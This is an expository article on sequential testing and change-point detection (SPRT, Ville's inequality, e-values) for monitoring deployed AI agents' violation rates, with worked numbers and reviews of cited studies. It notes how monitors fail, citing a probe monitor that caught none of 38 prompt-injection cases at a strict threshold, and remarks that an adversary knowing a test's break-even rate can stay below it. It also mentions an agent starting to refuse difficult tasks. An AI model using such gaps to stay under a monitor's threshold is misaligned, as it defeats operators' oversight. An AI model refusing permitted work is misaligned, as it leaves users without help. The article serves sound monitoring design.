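# Sequential hypothesis testing and change-point detection for monitoring deployed AI agents

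## Agent behaviour as a stream of scores

Sequential hypothesis testing and change-point detection are two branches of statistics for data that arrive one observation at a time. In a sequential test, the analyst weighs a stated hypothesis against the data after each observation and may stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Change-point detection monitors a process that may shift at an unknown time and aims to raise an alarm soon after it does. Abraham Wald and others founded sequential testing in the 1940s, and E. S. Page published the best-known change detector in a 1954 paper on continuous inspection. In the classic application of both methods, a factory inspector samples parts from a production line.

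An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching files, calling software tools and sending messages. It chooses its next action based on the results. The operator of a deployed agent is in much the same position as the inspector. Tasks go through one after another, most of them without trouble, and the operator has to decide while the work continues whether something has gone wrong.

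Tests before release cannot settle how an agent will behave once deployed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that such tests mostly take place in controlled environments and that a model may behave differently when given the same input twice. The study drew on three workshops and 87 papers. Practitioners reported that they lacked performance baselines and the "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, had difficulty detecting drift, and often had no correct answers to check outputs against. The study did not measure how common each difficulty is or test remedies. NIST's accompanying announcement, *New Report*, lists how often to monitor as an open question. The question is partly about money and staff and partly statistical, because an ordinary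 test loses its guaranteed error rate when it is repeated as data arrive.

Fast detection matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent can move money or delete records before anyone reads its output. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls in a human. The need for it grows as the agent's actions become higher-stakes and harder to reverse, and as the agent gets more freedom to choose tools and keep memories. Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly calibrated monitor either overwhelms its users with alarms or misses important failures.

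Little research on validating agents has focused on change over time. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on agent validation by their main concern. Of these, 105 dealt with behavioural evaluation and only 14 with temporal validity, which is roughly whether behaviour stays acceptable as the agent's memory, software and workflows change. The imbalance is large, although a single reviewer screened the papers and the counts don't measure their quality.

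### From record to score

An agent that handles refund requests might look up the order, read the refund policy, issue the refund and write to the customer. Each of these actions is a step, and the complete task is an episode. The record of an episode consists of the customer's request, the model's messages and tool calls, and the tools' outputs. A statistical test can't use this record until it is turned into a number.

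Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes each completed interaction as a triple Xₜ = (Pₜ, Rₜ, Uₜ). Pₜ is the prompt or context, which for an agent includes earlier messages and tool results; Rₜ is the model's response; and Uₜ is the feedback that follows from a user, a tool or the environment. A scoring function takes the triple and the history before it and returns a monitored score Sₜ. In practice the scoring function is a verifier, meaning a judge model, a safety classifier or a fixed rule. The score may be a number, such as an estimated probability of failure, or a yes or no.

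The monitor receives only the sequence of scores S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on. If the refund agent starts to disclose customers' addresses while the verifier checks only the refund amounts, the scores will look the same as before, and no statistical method applied to them can detect the disclosures. The scores also include the verifier's mistakes. A "violation rate" is strictly the rate at which the verifier reports violations, so it can jump when the operator switches judge models even if the agent has not changed.

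Xie's main point is that an agent's responses depend on one another, unlike the independent observations in textbook examples such as coin tosses. An agent's context at one step contains its own earlier responses, and users adapt their requests to what they received last time. Xie therefore treats each response as a draw from a distribution that depends on the whole history so far. This means an operator who assumes independence has to justify it. The article is an invited discussion piece with no experiments, so it cannot show how strong the dependence is in any real deployment.

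### Steps, episodes and independent trials

The choice of unit matters because an agent's steps depend on one another. Suppose the refund agent misreads the policy at its second step and acts on the misreading at the next five. A verifier that scores every step will report five violations, though the agent made one mistake. An analyst who treats the five as independent trials will badly overstate the evidence.

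The same choice affects false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, considers a harmless task that offers n occasions for an alarm, each with a false-alarm probability of p. If the occasions are independent, the chance that the task sets off at least one alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, that is 22.6% for five occasions and 40.1% for ten. Without independence, the chance can be anywhere from p to np (or 1, if np is larger than 1). It is p if the alarms always occur together and np if no two ever occur in the same task. An operator who knows only the false-alarm rate per step therefore can't tell how many harmless tasks will be sent to reviewers.

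Gao also shows that a monitor can rank individual attempts well and still miss unsafe cases when its alarm threshold is set to limit false alarms. The experiment used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions hidden in tool results can divert an agent from its task. One monitor, a classifier on the model's internal activations, gave an unsafe attempt a higher score than a safe one in about 92% of pairs. Gao then grouped ten attempts at the same case into one unit and set a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of units. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The test is small, with slightly fewer such cases than the 40 Gao had required in advance, and the ten attempts per case were intended as a stress test, not to represent normal use.

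The number of independent units also limits what an operator can learn about false alarms. Under Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless units to certify, with 95% confidence, a threshold whose false-alarm rate is at most 5%, and at least 29 for a 10% rate. On ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for web agents, Gao had only 23, too few to certify a threshold at either rate, and extra rows from the same units would not have helped.

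For most purposes, the episode is a better unit than the step. A reviewer has to look at the whole episode, and the scores of two episodes usually depend less on each other than the scores of two steps in the same episode. But an episode can be scored only after the task ends, which is too late to stop an irreversible payment. Episodes are also not fully independent, because a broken tool can cause failures across an afternoon's episodes, and an agent with persistent memory can carry an error from one customer to the next.

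### Two kinds of error, and delay

Suppose each episode an agent completes receives one of two scores, "violation" or "no violation". The violation rate is normally 2%, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 10%.

The null hypothesis describes normal behaviour, and the operator keeps it until the evidence against it is strong enough. Here, it is that each episode has a 2% chance of a violation. The alternative describes the abnormal behaviour the test is meant to detect, here a 10% chance of a violation per episode. A false alarm is an alarm while the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability of an alarm when the alternative is true. Detection delay is the number of observations between the start of the abnormal behaviour and the alarm.

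Suppose the operator runs an ordinary fixed-size test, scoring 100 episodes and raising an alarm if five or more are violations. By the binomial formula, the false-alarm probability is 5.1% and the power is 97.6%. Requiring six violations would lower the false-alarm probability to 1.5% but also reduce the power to 94.2%. Any test involves a trade-off like this, and only more data or better scores can improve both figures at once.

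The longer an alarm is delayed, the more violations occur. At the 10% rate, 100 episodes contain ten violations on average, eight more than normal. The operator can raise the alarm at the fifth violation instead of waiting for the end of the batch. This leaves the error probabilities unchanged because the count can only go up. At the 10% rate, the fifth violation comes on average at the 50th episode.

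### Why repeated testing fails

The 5% applies to a single batch, but the operator keeps testing new batches as deployment continues. If each test has a false-alarm probability of exactly 5%, the chance that a healthy agent passes 20 independent batches without an alarm is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 35.8%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 64.2%. An agent that finishes 100 tasks a day would complete those 20 batches in under three weeks.

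Many operators would instead keep a single growing data set and rerun the test on all of it every day. Successive looks then share most of their data, so the false-alarm probability climbs more slowly than it does for separate batches, but it still climbs. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings against this practice to the 1940s and quotes the statistician Francis Anscombe's name for it, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". A person who keeps adding data and retesting will eventually get a significant result. Despite these warnings, in a survey of over 2,000 psychologists that the paper cites, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance.

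Software companies ran into the problem with A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a page to different users and watch the results on a dashboard. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) describes how people who stop such a test when the dashboard looks favourable get false positives at well above the nominal rate. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates the effect in survey research. Simulated respondents chose between two profiles at random, so every true effect was zero. The analysis computed a conventional p-value (the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed) after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, or 241 times in all. Over 1,000 repetitions, the conventional test's false positive rate was far above its nominal 5%, while that of a method designed for continuous monitoring stayed below 5%.

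One fix is to use a stricter threshold at each look. The upper bound np holds however the looks depend on one another, so 20 looks at 0.25% each have a combined false-alarm probability of at most 5%. In the 100-episode test, this raises the alarm threshold from five violations to eight and lowers the power of each batch from 97.6% to 79.4%. The larger problem is that the operator must set the number of looks in advance, and nobody knows that number in a deployment with no end date.

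### A fair bet against the null

The solution is to measure evidence on a scale that repeated looking does not distort. Ramdas and colleagues explain this scale through gambling. A bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on each episode in turn. A violation multiplies the money by 5, and an episode without a violation multiplies it by 0.918. If the null hypothesis is true and the violation rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918, which equals 1, so the bet is fair. If the violation rate is instead 10%, the average multiplier is 1.33, and the money tends to grow.

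Each multiplier is the probability of an outcome under the alternative divided by its probability under the null. This gives 5 for a violation (10% / 2%) and 0.918 for an episode without one (90% / 98%). The bettor's wealth is therefore the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the data so far under the alternative divided by their probability under the null. Large wealth is evidence against the null because the bets are fair if the null is true, and fair bets are unlikely to make the bettor rich.

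Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. How hard it is to get rich has an exact answer, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. If Mₜ is a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative, then for any α between 0 and 1

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α.

For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. A bettor who plays fair games forever and checks the balance after each one has at most a 5% chance of ever seeing it reach 20.

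Suppose the bettor stops the first time the balance reaches 20. No rule for when to stop can make a fair game profitable, so the expected final balance is still at most 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than one in twenty, say 6%, the runs that reached it would alone contribute at least 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 to the expected balance. The other runs could not reduce that total, because a balance is never negative. The expected balance would then exceed 1, which is impossible, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most one in twenty.

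An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 thus has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the deployment. The operator can check the wealth any number of times and need not decide beforehand when to stop. Statisticians call this guarantee anytime-valid. The wealth need not come from a simple likelihood ratio. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an e-value as any non-negative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. An e-process is the running version, which keeps to that limit whenever one stops.

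A test that allows repeated looks needs more violations to raise an alarm. At the 100th episode, five violations are enough for significance in the single-look test, but the bettor needs seven to have a balance of at least 20. With six the balance is 5.2. With five it is 0.96, slightly less than the bettor started with, which means that five violations in 100 episodes are about equally probable at a 2% rate and at a 10% rate. Ville's bound is also slightly loose when the balance moves in jumps. If the first two episodes both contain violations, the balance goes from 5 to 25 without ever equalling 20, and such jumps keep the true false-alarm probability somewhat below 5%. Ramdas and colleagues regard the loss as minor in practice.

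For agents, the most useful feature is that the observations need not be independent. Each bet only has to be fair, or worse than fair for the bettor, given the history up to that point. In the example, the guarantee holds as long as the chance of a violation in the next episode never exceeds 2% under normal behaviour, whatever came before. This condition is weaker than independence, but scoring by step can easily break it. If the refund agent repeats one misreading over five steps and each counts as a violation, a single error multiplies the balance by 5 five times, or by 3,125. After the first of those steps, the chance of another violation was far above 2%, so the bet was no longer fair. The guarantee from Ville's inequality does not hold when the null hypothesis misdescribes normal behaviour.

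### Failing runs, high rates and changes

An operator who wants to know whether the current run will fail can monitor the stream of verifier scores after each step. *E-valuator* (2025), a method by Sadhuka and colleagues, tests the null hypothesis that the run will end in a correct output against the alternative that it will not, so a false alarm is an alarm on a run that would have succeeded. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that the method divides the probability of the scores so far among failed runs by their probability among successful runs, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm on a successful run is then at most α. Because the ratio uses the joint probability of the whole sequence, the steps may depend on one another in any way, provided the operator knows or can estimate those probabilities well. The limit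 applies to each run separately, so with α at 5%, an operator with 1,000 successful runs a day should expect up to 50 false alarms a day.

A separate test checks whether the agent's violation rate is too high. Its stream runs across episodes, its null hypothesis is a rate of 2%, and a 5% false-alarm probability can cover the entire deployment. The standard tool is Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which stops when the likelihood ratio crosses an upper or lower boundary. The rate can be unacceptable even if no single run looks suspicious, and one failed run is compatible with an acceptable rate.

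Xie puts a different question at the centre of deployment: "Has the system's behavior changed?" The null hypothesis is now that the scores follow the same distribution throughout, and the alternative is that they switch to another at an unknown time. Xie defines the alarm time as the first t at which a detection statistic, computed from all the scores so far, exceeds a threshold b. The operator sets b to control false alarms under normal conditions. An agent that has violated policy in 6% of its episodes since its first day has too high a rate, but its behaviour has not changed. A change can also lower the rate, for example from 2% to almost zero if the agent begins to refuse difficult tasks.

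The distinction affects how quickly an alarm can come. After 100 episodes without a violation, the bettor's balance has fallen to about 0.0002. If the agent's violation rate then rises to 10%, the balance has to grow 100,000-fold to reach 20, so the earlier good record delays the alarm. Change detectors such as Page's CUSUM avoid this delay by resetting the accumulated evidence to its starting level whenever it would fall below that level.

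## Sequential tests with a fixed alternative

The bettor's game can end only in an alarm, but operators often also need to conclude that the agent is fine, so that reviewers can look elsewhere. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which can reach either conclusion. It uses the same likelihood ratio but adds a lower boundary, where the test stops and accepts that the agent is fine.

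### Two boundaries

The SPRT compares two exact hypotheses about the data. In the running example, the null hypothesis (H₀) is a violation rate of 2% and the alternative (H₁) is a rate of 10%. The operator chooses two constants, A below 1 and B above 1, and computes the likelihood ratio after each episode. If the ratio is at least B, the operator stops and accepts the alternative, which here means raising an alarm. If it is at most A, the operator stops and accepts the null. Between A and B, the evidence is too weak for a decision, so the operator scores another episode.

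Logarithms make the bookkeeping easier because they turn multiplication into addition. Let xᵢ be 1 if episode i contains a violation and 0 if it does not, and write p₀ for 2% and p₁ for 10%. The log-likelihood ratio after n episodes is

Λₙ = Σ [ xᵢ log(p₁/p₀) + (1 − xᵢ) log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) ].

A violation adds log 5, or 1.609. An episode without a violation subtracts 0.085, so it takes about 19 such episodes to cancel one violation.

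The boundaries follow from the errors the operator is willing to risk. In Wald (1945), *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding between 2 Courses of Action*, the investigator picks two such risks, each tied to one chosen value of the quantity under test. Here α is the false-alarm probability, and β is the probability of accepting the null when the rate is 10%. Every sequence of scores that ends at the upper boundary is at least B times as probable under the alternative as under the null. Adding up all those sequences gives 1 − β ≥ Bα. The same argument at the lower boundary gives β ≤ A(1 − α). If the ratio always landed exactly on a boundary, both inequalities would be equalities, and solving them gives

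B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α).

With both error rates at 5%, B is 19 and A is 1/19, so the boundaries for the log-likelihood ratio are about plus and minus 2.94. B is slightly lower than the threshold of 20 from Ville's inequality because the lower boundary stops some runs that would otherwise have ended in a false alarm.

An operator could run this test with a tally sheet. The test raises an alarm if the second violation comes within the first five episodes, the third within 25, or the fourth within 45, and each further violation extends the window by about 20 episodes. It gives a verdict of "normal" after 35 episodes with no violations, 55 with one, or 75 with two.

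An agent with a 10% rate would have had only about a 5% chance of getting that verdict, but the verdict does not establish that the rate is 2%. The operator of a live agent would then start a new test from zero, so that weeks of good behaviour don't delay the detection of a later change, but each new test brings its own risk of a false alarm.

### How many episodes it takes

Wald's lemma gives the average length of the test. The expected final value of the log-likelihood ratio equals the expected number of episodes times the average change per episode. At a 10% violation rate, the average change is 0.10 × 1.609 − 0.90 × 0.085 = 0.0843. The log-likelihood ratio ends at about +2.94 with probability 95% and at about −2.94 with probability 5%, for an average of 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0843 gives 31 episodes. At a 2% rate, the log-likelihood ratio falls by 0.0513 per episode on average, and the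 same division gives 52 episodes.

A test with a fixed sample size needs about 82 episodes to achieve the same two error rates, by the usual normal approximation. The SPRT therefore needs about 37% fewer episodes when the agent is normal and 62% fewer when its violation rate is 10%. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test* gives an average saving of half or more in many cases.

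Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test with error probabilities no larger than those of a given SPRT needs at least as many observations on average under both hypotheses. Among these tests, the SPRT is therefore the quickest on average both to clear a good agent and to catch a bad one, which is surprising because one might expect a trade-off between the two.

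The theorem concerns two simple hypotheses, meaning that each one fixes the distribution of the data completely, as "the rate is 10%" does and "the rate is above 2%" does not. An operator can still use the SPRT to test whether the rate is at most 2% or at least 10%, because rates below 2% or above 10% are easier to classify than the end points themselves. However, the optimality holds only at exactly 2% and 10%.

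The observations must also be independent with the same distribution throughout, which is harder to defend for agents. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the two inequalities that limit the error rates still hold for dependent data if the operator uses the correct likelihood ratio, but that ratio can be hard to compute and the formulas for the average sample size no longer apply. An operator who keeps adding 1.609 per violation when violations come in clusters is using the wrong ratio, so the inequalities don't guarantee the error rates. For one form of clustering, where a fault in an item may share a cause with others, BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, a standard from the British standards body, advises inspectors to score the whole item as conforming or not instead of counting each fault. For agents, this means scoring each episode instead of each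 step.

Some tests also run much longer than average. In the running example, about 13% of tests on a normal agent are still undecided after 89 episodes, as are about 7% of tests on an agent with a 10% violation rate. An operator who can run only a limited number of episodes has to stop such tests early and force a decision, which changes the error rates.

### Overshoot

The figures of 31 and 52 assume that the log-likelihood ratio stops exactly on a boundary, which almost never happens. A violation adds 1.609 at once, usually taking the log-likelihood ratio well past 2.94, just as the bettor's balance can jump past 20. This excess is called overshoot. When the violation rate is 10%, the log-likelihood ratio averages about 3.5 at an alarm, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 34, although the operator asked for only 19. Overshoot is much smaller at the lower boundary because the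 log-likelihood ratio approaches it in steps of 0.085.

Overshoot makes the test slower and more cautious than its design. *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, a US Census Bureau research report, accordingly describes the SPRT for yes-or-no data as meeting its two error targets approximately. For the running example, one can count every possible path to a decision and compare the results with the approximations:

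| | Approximation | Exact count |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm probability at 2% | 5% | 3.0% |
| Probability of missing a 10% rate | 5% | 4.9% |
| Average episodes at a 2% rate | 52 | 55 |
| Average episodes at a 10% rate | 31 | 38 |
| Episodes in a fixed-size test | 82 | 89 |

Rounding also affects the fixed-size test, because it can only count whole violations. The smallest such test that keeps both error rates under 5% scores 89 episodes and raises an alarm at five violations. The SPRT still has its advantage under the exact calculation, but an operator who promised detection in 31 episodes would be about a fifth too optimistic.

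### The break-even rate

All of these figures describe an agent whose violation rate is either 2% or 10%. A real agent can go wrong at any rate. If its true rate is p, the log-likelihood ratio changes on average by

p × 1.609 − (1 − p) × 0.085

per episode. Setting this to zero and solving for p gives 0.085/(1.609 + 0.085), or about 5.0%. This is the break-even rate. Above it, evidence for the alternative accumulates. Below it, the evidence accumulates in favour of the null, even if the null is false.

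If an agent violates policy in 4% of its episodes, twice its normal rate, the log-likelihood ratio falls by 0.017 per episode on average. The test can only choose between rates of 2% and 10%, and the data fit 2% slightly better. An exact count shows that the test returns "normal" about 74% of the time. Even at 6%, three times the normal rate and just above the break-even rate, it returns "normal" more than a third of the time.

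Removing the lower boundary and waiting longer does not solve the problem. When the rate is 4%, the bettor, who has no lower boundary, multiplies the balance by 1.08 per episode on average, but this average comes from a few very lucky runs while the typical balance shrinks towards zero. At this rate, the balance raised to the power 0.273 stays constant on average, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of an alarm. A balance of 20 corresponds to 2.27 on that scale, so the chance of ever reaching it is at most 1/2.27, or 44%. Most agents at this rate will never trigger an alarm, however long the operator watches, although each commits about 200 more violations than a normal agent over 10,000 episodes.

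The test is also slow near the break-even rate, because the evidence there favors neither hypothesis on average and the ratio reaches a boundary only by chance. In the tables of University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution*, a test of 1% against 3% with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate takes an average of 216 observations when the true rate is 1%, 181 when it is 3%, and 290 when it is at the break-even rate of 1.8%.

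With strict error rates, the SPRT can even lose its advantage over a fixed-size test there, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics warns. In the running example, the SPRT takes about 63 episodes on average at break-even when both error rates are 5%, still fewer than 82. If the operator lowers both error rates to 0.1%, the SPRT takes about 348 episodes at break-even and the fixed-size test about 289. (These are first-order figures, before overshoot.)

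The statisticians Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss responded by asking which test has the smallest worst-case average length. Gary Lorden's answer uses a third rate between the two hypotheses. The operator tests both 2% and 10% against this middle rate and stops when there is strong evidence against either one. The operator raises an alarm if the evidence is against 2% and accepts the agent as normal if it is against 10%. With a well-chosen middle rate, the worst-case average length approaches the minimum as the error rates become small. The operator reaches a verdict sooner at the intermediate rates where testing is slow, but may still accept an agent at 4% as normal.

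### AgentAssay

Developers face the same decision before release, when they have changed an agent's prompt, model or tools and need to know whether it has become worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report with open-source software, applies the SPRT to this problem. Each trial is a complete run of the agent on a test scenario, which an evaluator scores as a pass or a fail. A full run on a top model can cost several dollars, so using fewer trials saves money.

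The null hypothesis is that the agent's pass rate is at least a threshold θ, and the alternative is that it is at most θ − δ, where δ is the smallest drop the developer wants to catch. In Bhardwaj's worked example, θ is 90%, δ is 10 percentage points, the false-alarm probability is 5% and the miss probability is 10%. Each failed trial adds 0.693 to the log-likelihood ratio, and each passed trial subtracts 0.118. The test returns FAIL if the ratio reaches 2.89 and PASS if it reaches −2.25. At a pass rate of about 85.5%, the ratio neither rises nor falls on average, so an agent whose pass rate drops from 90% to 87% will usually pass.

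Bhardwaj's worked example contains numerical errors. It gives 109 trials for a fixed-size test, 52 for the SPRT if the agent is unchanged, and 34 for the SPRT if the agent's pass rate has dropped to 80%. Bhardwaj's own formulas give about 190, 54 and 54. The 190 is too high for a fair comparison because the formula is two-sided and includes a factor of 2 that applies only when comparing two measured samples. A one-sided test of a single pass rate needs about 101 trials. The SPRT therefore saves a little under half the trials, about what Wald's theory predicts.

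The measured savings are larger. Bhardwaj tested four models on scenarios in online shopping, customer support and code generation, with 25 repetitions for each of ten model-scenario combinations. The SPRT stopped after 22 trials, compared with 100 for the fixed-size test, and the average cost of a check fell 78%, from $0.287 to $0.064.

But every trial in the experiment passed. Without failures, the log-likelihood ratio drops by the same amount each time and reaches the PASS boundary at the same trial in every repetition, which is why Bhardwaj reports zero spread around the 22. This is also the fewest trials in which the test can reach PASS. The test takes longer for an agent with a true pass rate of 90%, because the agent sometimes fails and each failure cancels about six passes.

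The perfect record also left nothing for the SPRT to detect. Bhardwaj reports a power of 0.00 for both the SPRT and the fixed-size test and explains that no pass rate fell. The experiment therefore shows how few trials the SPRT needs to clear an agent that never fails, but it doesn't test the report's claim that the SPRT can use fewer trials with the same error guarantees. Testing that would require deliberately degraded agents, and Bhardwaj says such experiments are in preparation. Adding "behavioural fingerprints", numerical summaries of features such as tool use and output length, raised the reported power to 0.86. Without deliberately degraded agents, however, it is hard to tell how many of those detections were of real deterioration.

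Independence is easier to arrange in a test suite than in deployment because the developer controls the inputs and the order of the trials. Bhardwaj notes that it can still fail if a provider returns a stored response to a repeated input or updates the model partway through the test, and suggests varying the random seeds, shuffling the trials and keeping the testing period short.

AgentAssay also lets developers start the log-likelihood ratio from an earlier version's results instead of from zero. This can reduce the number of trials needed, but if the earlier version behaved differently, the new test begins with misleading evidence. Bhardwaj estimates that, in the worst case, 20 earlier trials could raise the false-alarm probability from 5% to 37%. The option is a poor fit for regression testing, which is done because the new version may behave differently from the old one.

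### Choosing the alternative

Besides making the test faster, a fixed alternative gives the verdict a definite meaning. After a "normal" result in the running example, the operator can tell a manager or an auditor that the test would have caught a 10% violation rate about 95 times in 100. A test that only looks for departures from 2% can't support such a statement, because it isn't designed to detect a departure of any particular size.

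The alternative should reflect the harm the operator is prepared to tolerate, and it must be chosen before the data arrive. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for approving changes to deployed agents that applies this principle. The organisation declares a ceiling on harm and a floor on success, and the evidence must then show that the changed agent stays below the ceiling and above the floor. The procedure is not an SPRT, but it also requires the organisation to commit to numerical limits in advance.

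Letting an agent at 4% pass is reasonable if 10% is the lowest rate at which the operator would intervene. I suspect operators would more often pick 10% because it is a round number, and would be unhappy to learn that an agent can double its violation rate and still pass.

 A lower alternative closes most of the gap, at a price. The table gives first-order figures for three versions of the test, all with a 2% null and 5% error rates:

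| Alternative | Break-even rate | Average episodes at 2% | Average episodes at the alternative | Average episodes at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 52 | 31 | 31 |
| 6% | 3.7% | 140 | 99 | 41 |
| 4% | 2.9% | 418 | 334 | 58 |

Moving the alternative from 10% to 4% makes the test eight times as long for a normal agent, but the delay in catching a 10% rate only grows from 31 episodes to 58. For an agent that completes 100 tasks a day, the extra 27 episodes take a few hours, and the operator can now catch a doubling of the violation rate in three or four days. A low alternative therefore suits an operator with plenty of episodes and cheap scoring. A high one is better when each episode is expensive to run or score, or when a few dozen violations would already be a disaster.

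Every choice of alternative leaves some gap, because the break-even rate always lies between the null and the alternative. An adversary who knows the break-even rate can stay below it. An operator with no good reason to prefer one alternative can divide the starting money among bets on many rates, but the test will then detect each rate more slowly than if all the money were bet on it.

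## Sequential tests that leave the alternative open

A bettor who stakes everything on a 10% violation rate will probably never detect an agent whose actual rate is 4%. The bettor can avoid this by dividing the stake among several rates at the start, or by using the episodes so far to choose which rate to bet on next.

### Dividing the stake

Suppose the bettor splits one unit of money equally among four accounts, which bet on violation rates of 4%, 6%, 10% and 20%. Each account follows its own likelihood ratio L against the 2% null, and no money moves between accounts. The total is then the average of the four ratios:

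Mₜ = ¼ [Lₜ(4%) + Lₜ(6%) + Lₜ(10%) + Lₜ(20%)].

Under the null, the expected next value of each ratio is its present value, so the same is true of their average. The average also starts at 1 and never goes negative, so Ville's inequality applies as before. With α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 1/α, or 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures, which Ramdas and colleagues trace back to Ville and Wald.

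The weights can be unequal, but the bettor has to fix them before seeing the data. Following whichever account is doing best would be unsafe, because each account has up to a 5% chance of reaching 20 by luck, and the chance that at least one of the four does so is up to 20%. Similarly, Choi (2026) notes in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* that an operator may use a pilot batch to choose the bet, but must then exclude that batch from the test.

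When the stake is divided, a single ratio may have to climb higher before the alarm is raised. The average is always at least a quarter of the largest ratio, so the alarm comes at the latest when one ratio reaches 80. On the logarithmic scale, that ratio has to climb to at most log 80 = 4.38, instead of log 20 = 3.00 with an undivided stake. With K equally weighted alternatives, the extra climb is at most log K.

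As in Wald's lemma, the extra delay is roughly the extra climb divided by the average growth in evidence per episode. At a true rate of 4%, the account that bets on 4% grows by 0.0079 per episode, so the extra 1.39 costs about 175 episodes. The table applies the same first-order calculation to other rates, with an alarm at 20:

| True rate | All on the true rate | All on 10% | Divided among four rates |
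|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 378 episodes | most agents never caught | 553 episodes |
| 6% | 112 | 181 | 164 |
| 10% | 36 | 36 | 52 |
| 20% | 10 | 12 | 15 |

For an agent that completes 100 tasks a day, the operator who divides the stake detects a doubling of the violation rate in five or six days on average, but takes 16 episodes longer to detect a rise to 10%.

After 500 episodes with 20 violations, exactly 4%, the ratio is 52.8 for the 4% account, 7.2 for the 6% account, and practically zero for the 10% and 20% accounts. The average is 15, so one more violation in the same 500 episodes would have raised the alarm. The money on 10% and 20% is lost, but it was only half the original stake.

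Adding alternatives increases the delay slowly, because the delay grows with the logarithm of their number. With 100 rates instead of four, the first-order delay at 4% rises from 553 episodes to at most 958. How the bettor divides the stake among the rates matters more. If the bettor had spread it evenly over every rate from 2% to 100%, the balance after the same 500 episodes would be only about 1.2, because nearly all the money would have been on rates far above the agent's actual rate. An operator who mainly fears small increases should put most of the stake on low rates.

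Even with four accounts, the test will usually miss an agent at 2.5%, because the lowest break-even rate among them is 2.9%. A test that spreads its bets continuously down to the null rate of 2% will eventually detect any constant rate above 2%, but it would need thousands of episodes to detect a rate of 2.5%.

### Learning the bet

The bettor can also choose a new bet before every episode instead of dividing the money in advance. In the plug-in method, which Wald suggested in passing, the bettor estimates the violation rate from past episodes and bets on that estimate. As long as the estimate uses only earlier episodes, the expected multiplier under the null is 1, so a poor estimate slows the test but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

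A bettor who uses the raw observed rate as the estimate can lose the whole balance on one episode. If the first episode has no violation, the observed rate is zero, so the bettor stakes everything on the second episode having none either. The first violation then reduces the balance to zero, and no later evidence can restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and recommend smoothing the estimate. For example, the bettor could start as if there had already been one violation in 25 episodes. After 100 real episodes with ten violations, the next bet would use a rate of 11/125, or 8.8%.

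The same bets can be written in a form that also works for graded scores. Let Xₜ be a score between 0 and 1 whose mean under the null is μ. The bettor multiplies the balance by

1 + λₜ(Xₜ − μ),

where λₜ sets the size of the bet. In the running example, μ is 2% and λ = 4.08 gives back the familiar multipliers of 5 and 0.918. A judge model's 0.7 for "probably a violation" can go into this formula directly, without first being rounded to yes or no. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses bets of this kind to estimate accuracy on a benchmark, with a statistical model fitted to earlier results choosing both the questions and the bets. If the model rarely picks certain questions, the range of permissible bets shrinks.

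### Test martingales and e-processes

Both methods produce what Ramdas and colleagues call a test martingale. For a null hypothesis that consists of one distribution P, this is a process M that starts at 1, is never negative, and satisfies

E_P[Mₜ | everything up to t − 1] = Mₜ₋₁

at every t. If the equals sign is replaced by ≤, M is a test supermartingale, the wealth of a bettor whose games are fair or worse.

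An e-process meets a weaker condition. It is a non-negative process E for which

E_P[E_τ] ≤ 1 for every stopping time τ and every P in the null hypothesis.

A stopping time is any rule that uses only what has happened so far to decide whether to stop. Every test martingale is an e-process, but not every e-process is a test martingale. Equivalently, E is an e-process if, for each P in the null, some test martingale for that P is always at least as large as E. The martingale can be different for each P, so E need not be a test martingale itself. One can picture E as the smallest balance of a bettor who plays a separate game against each P.

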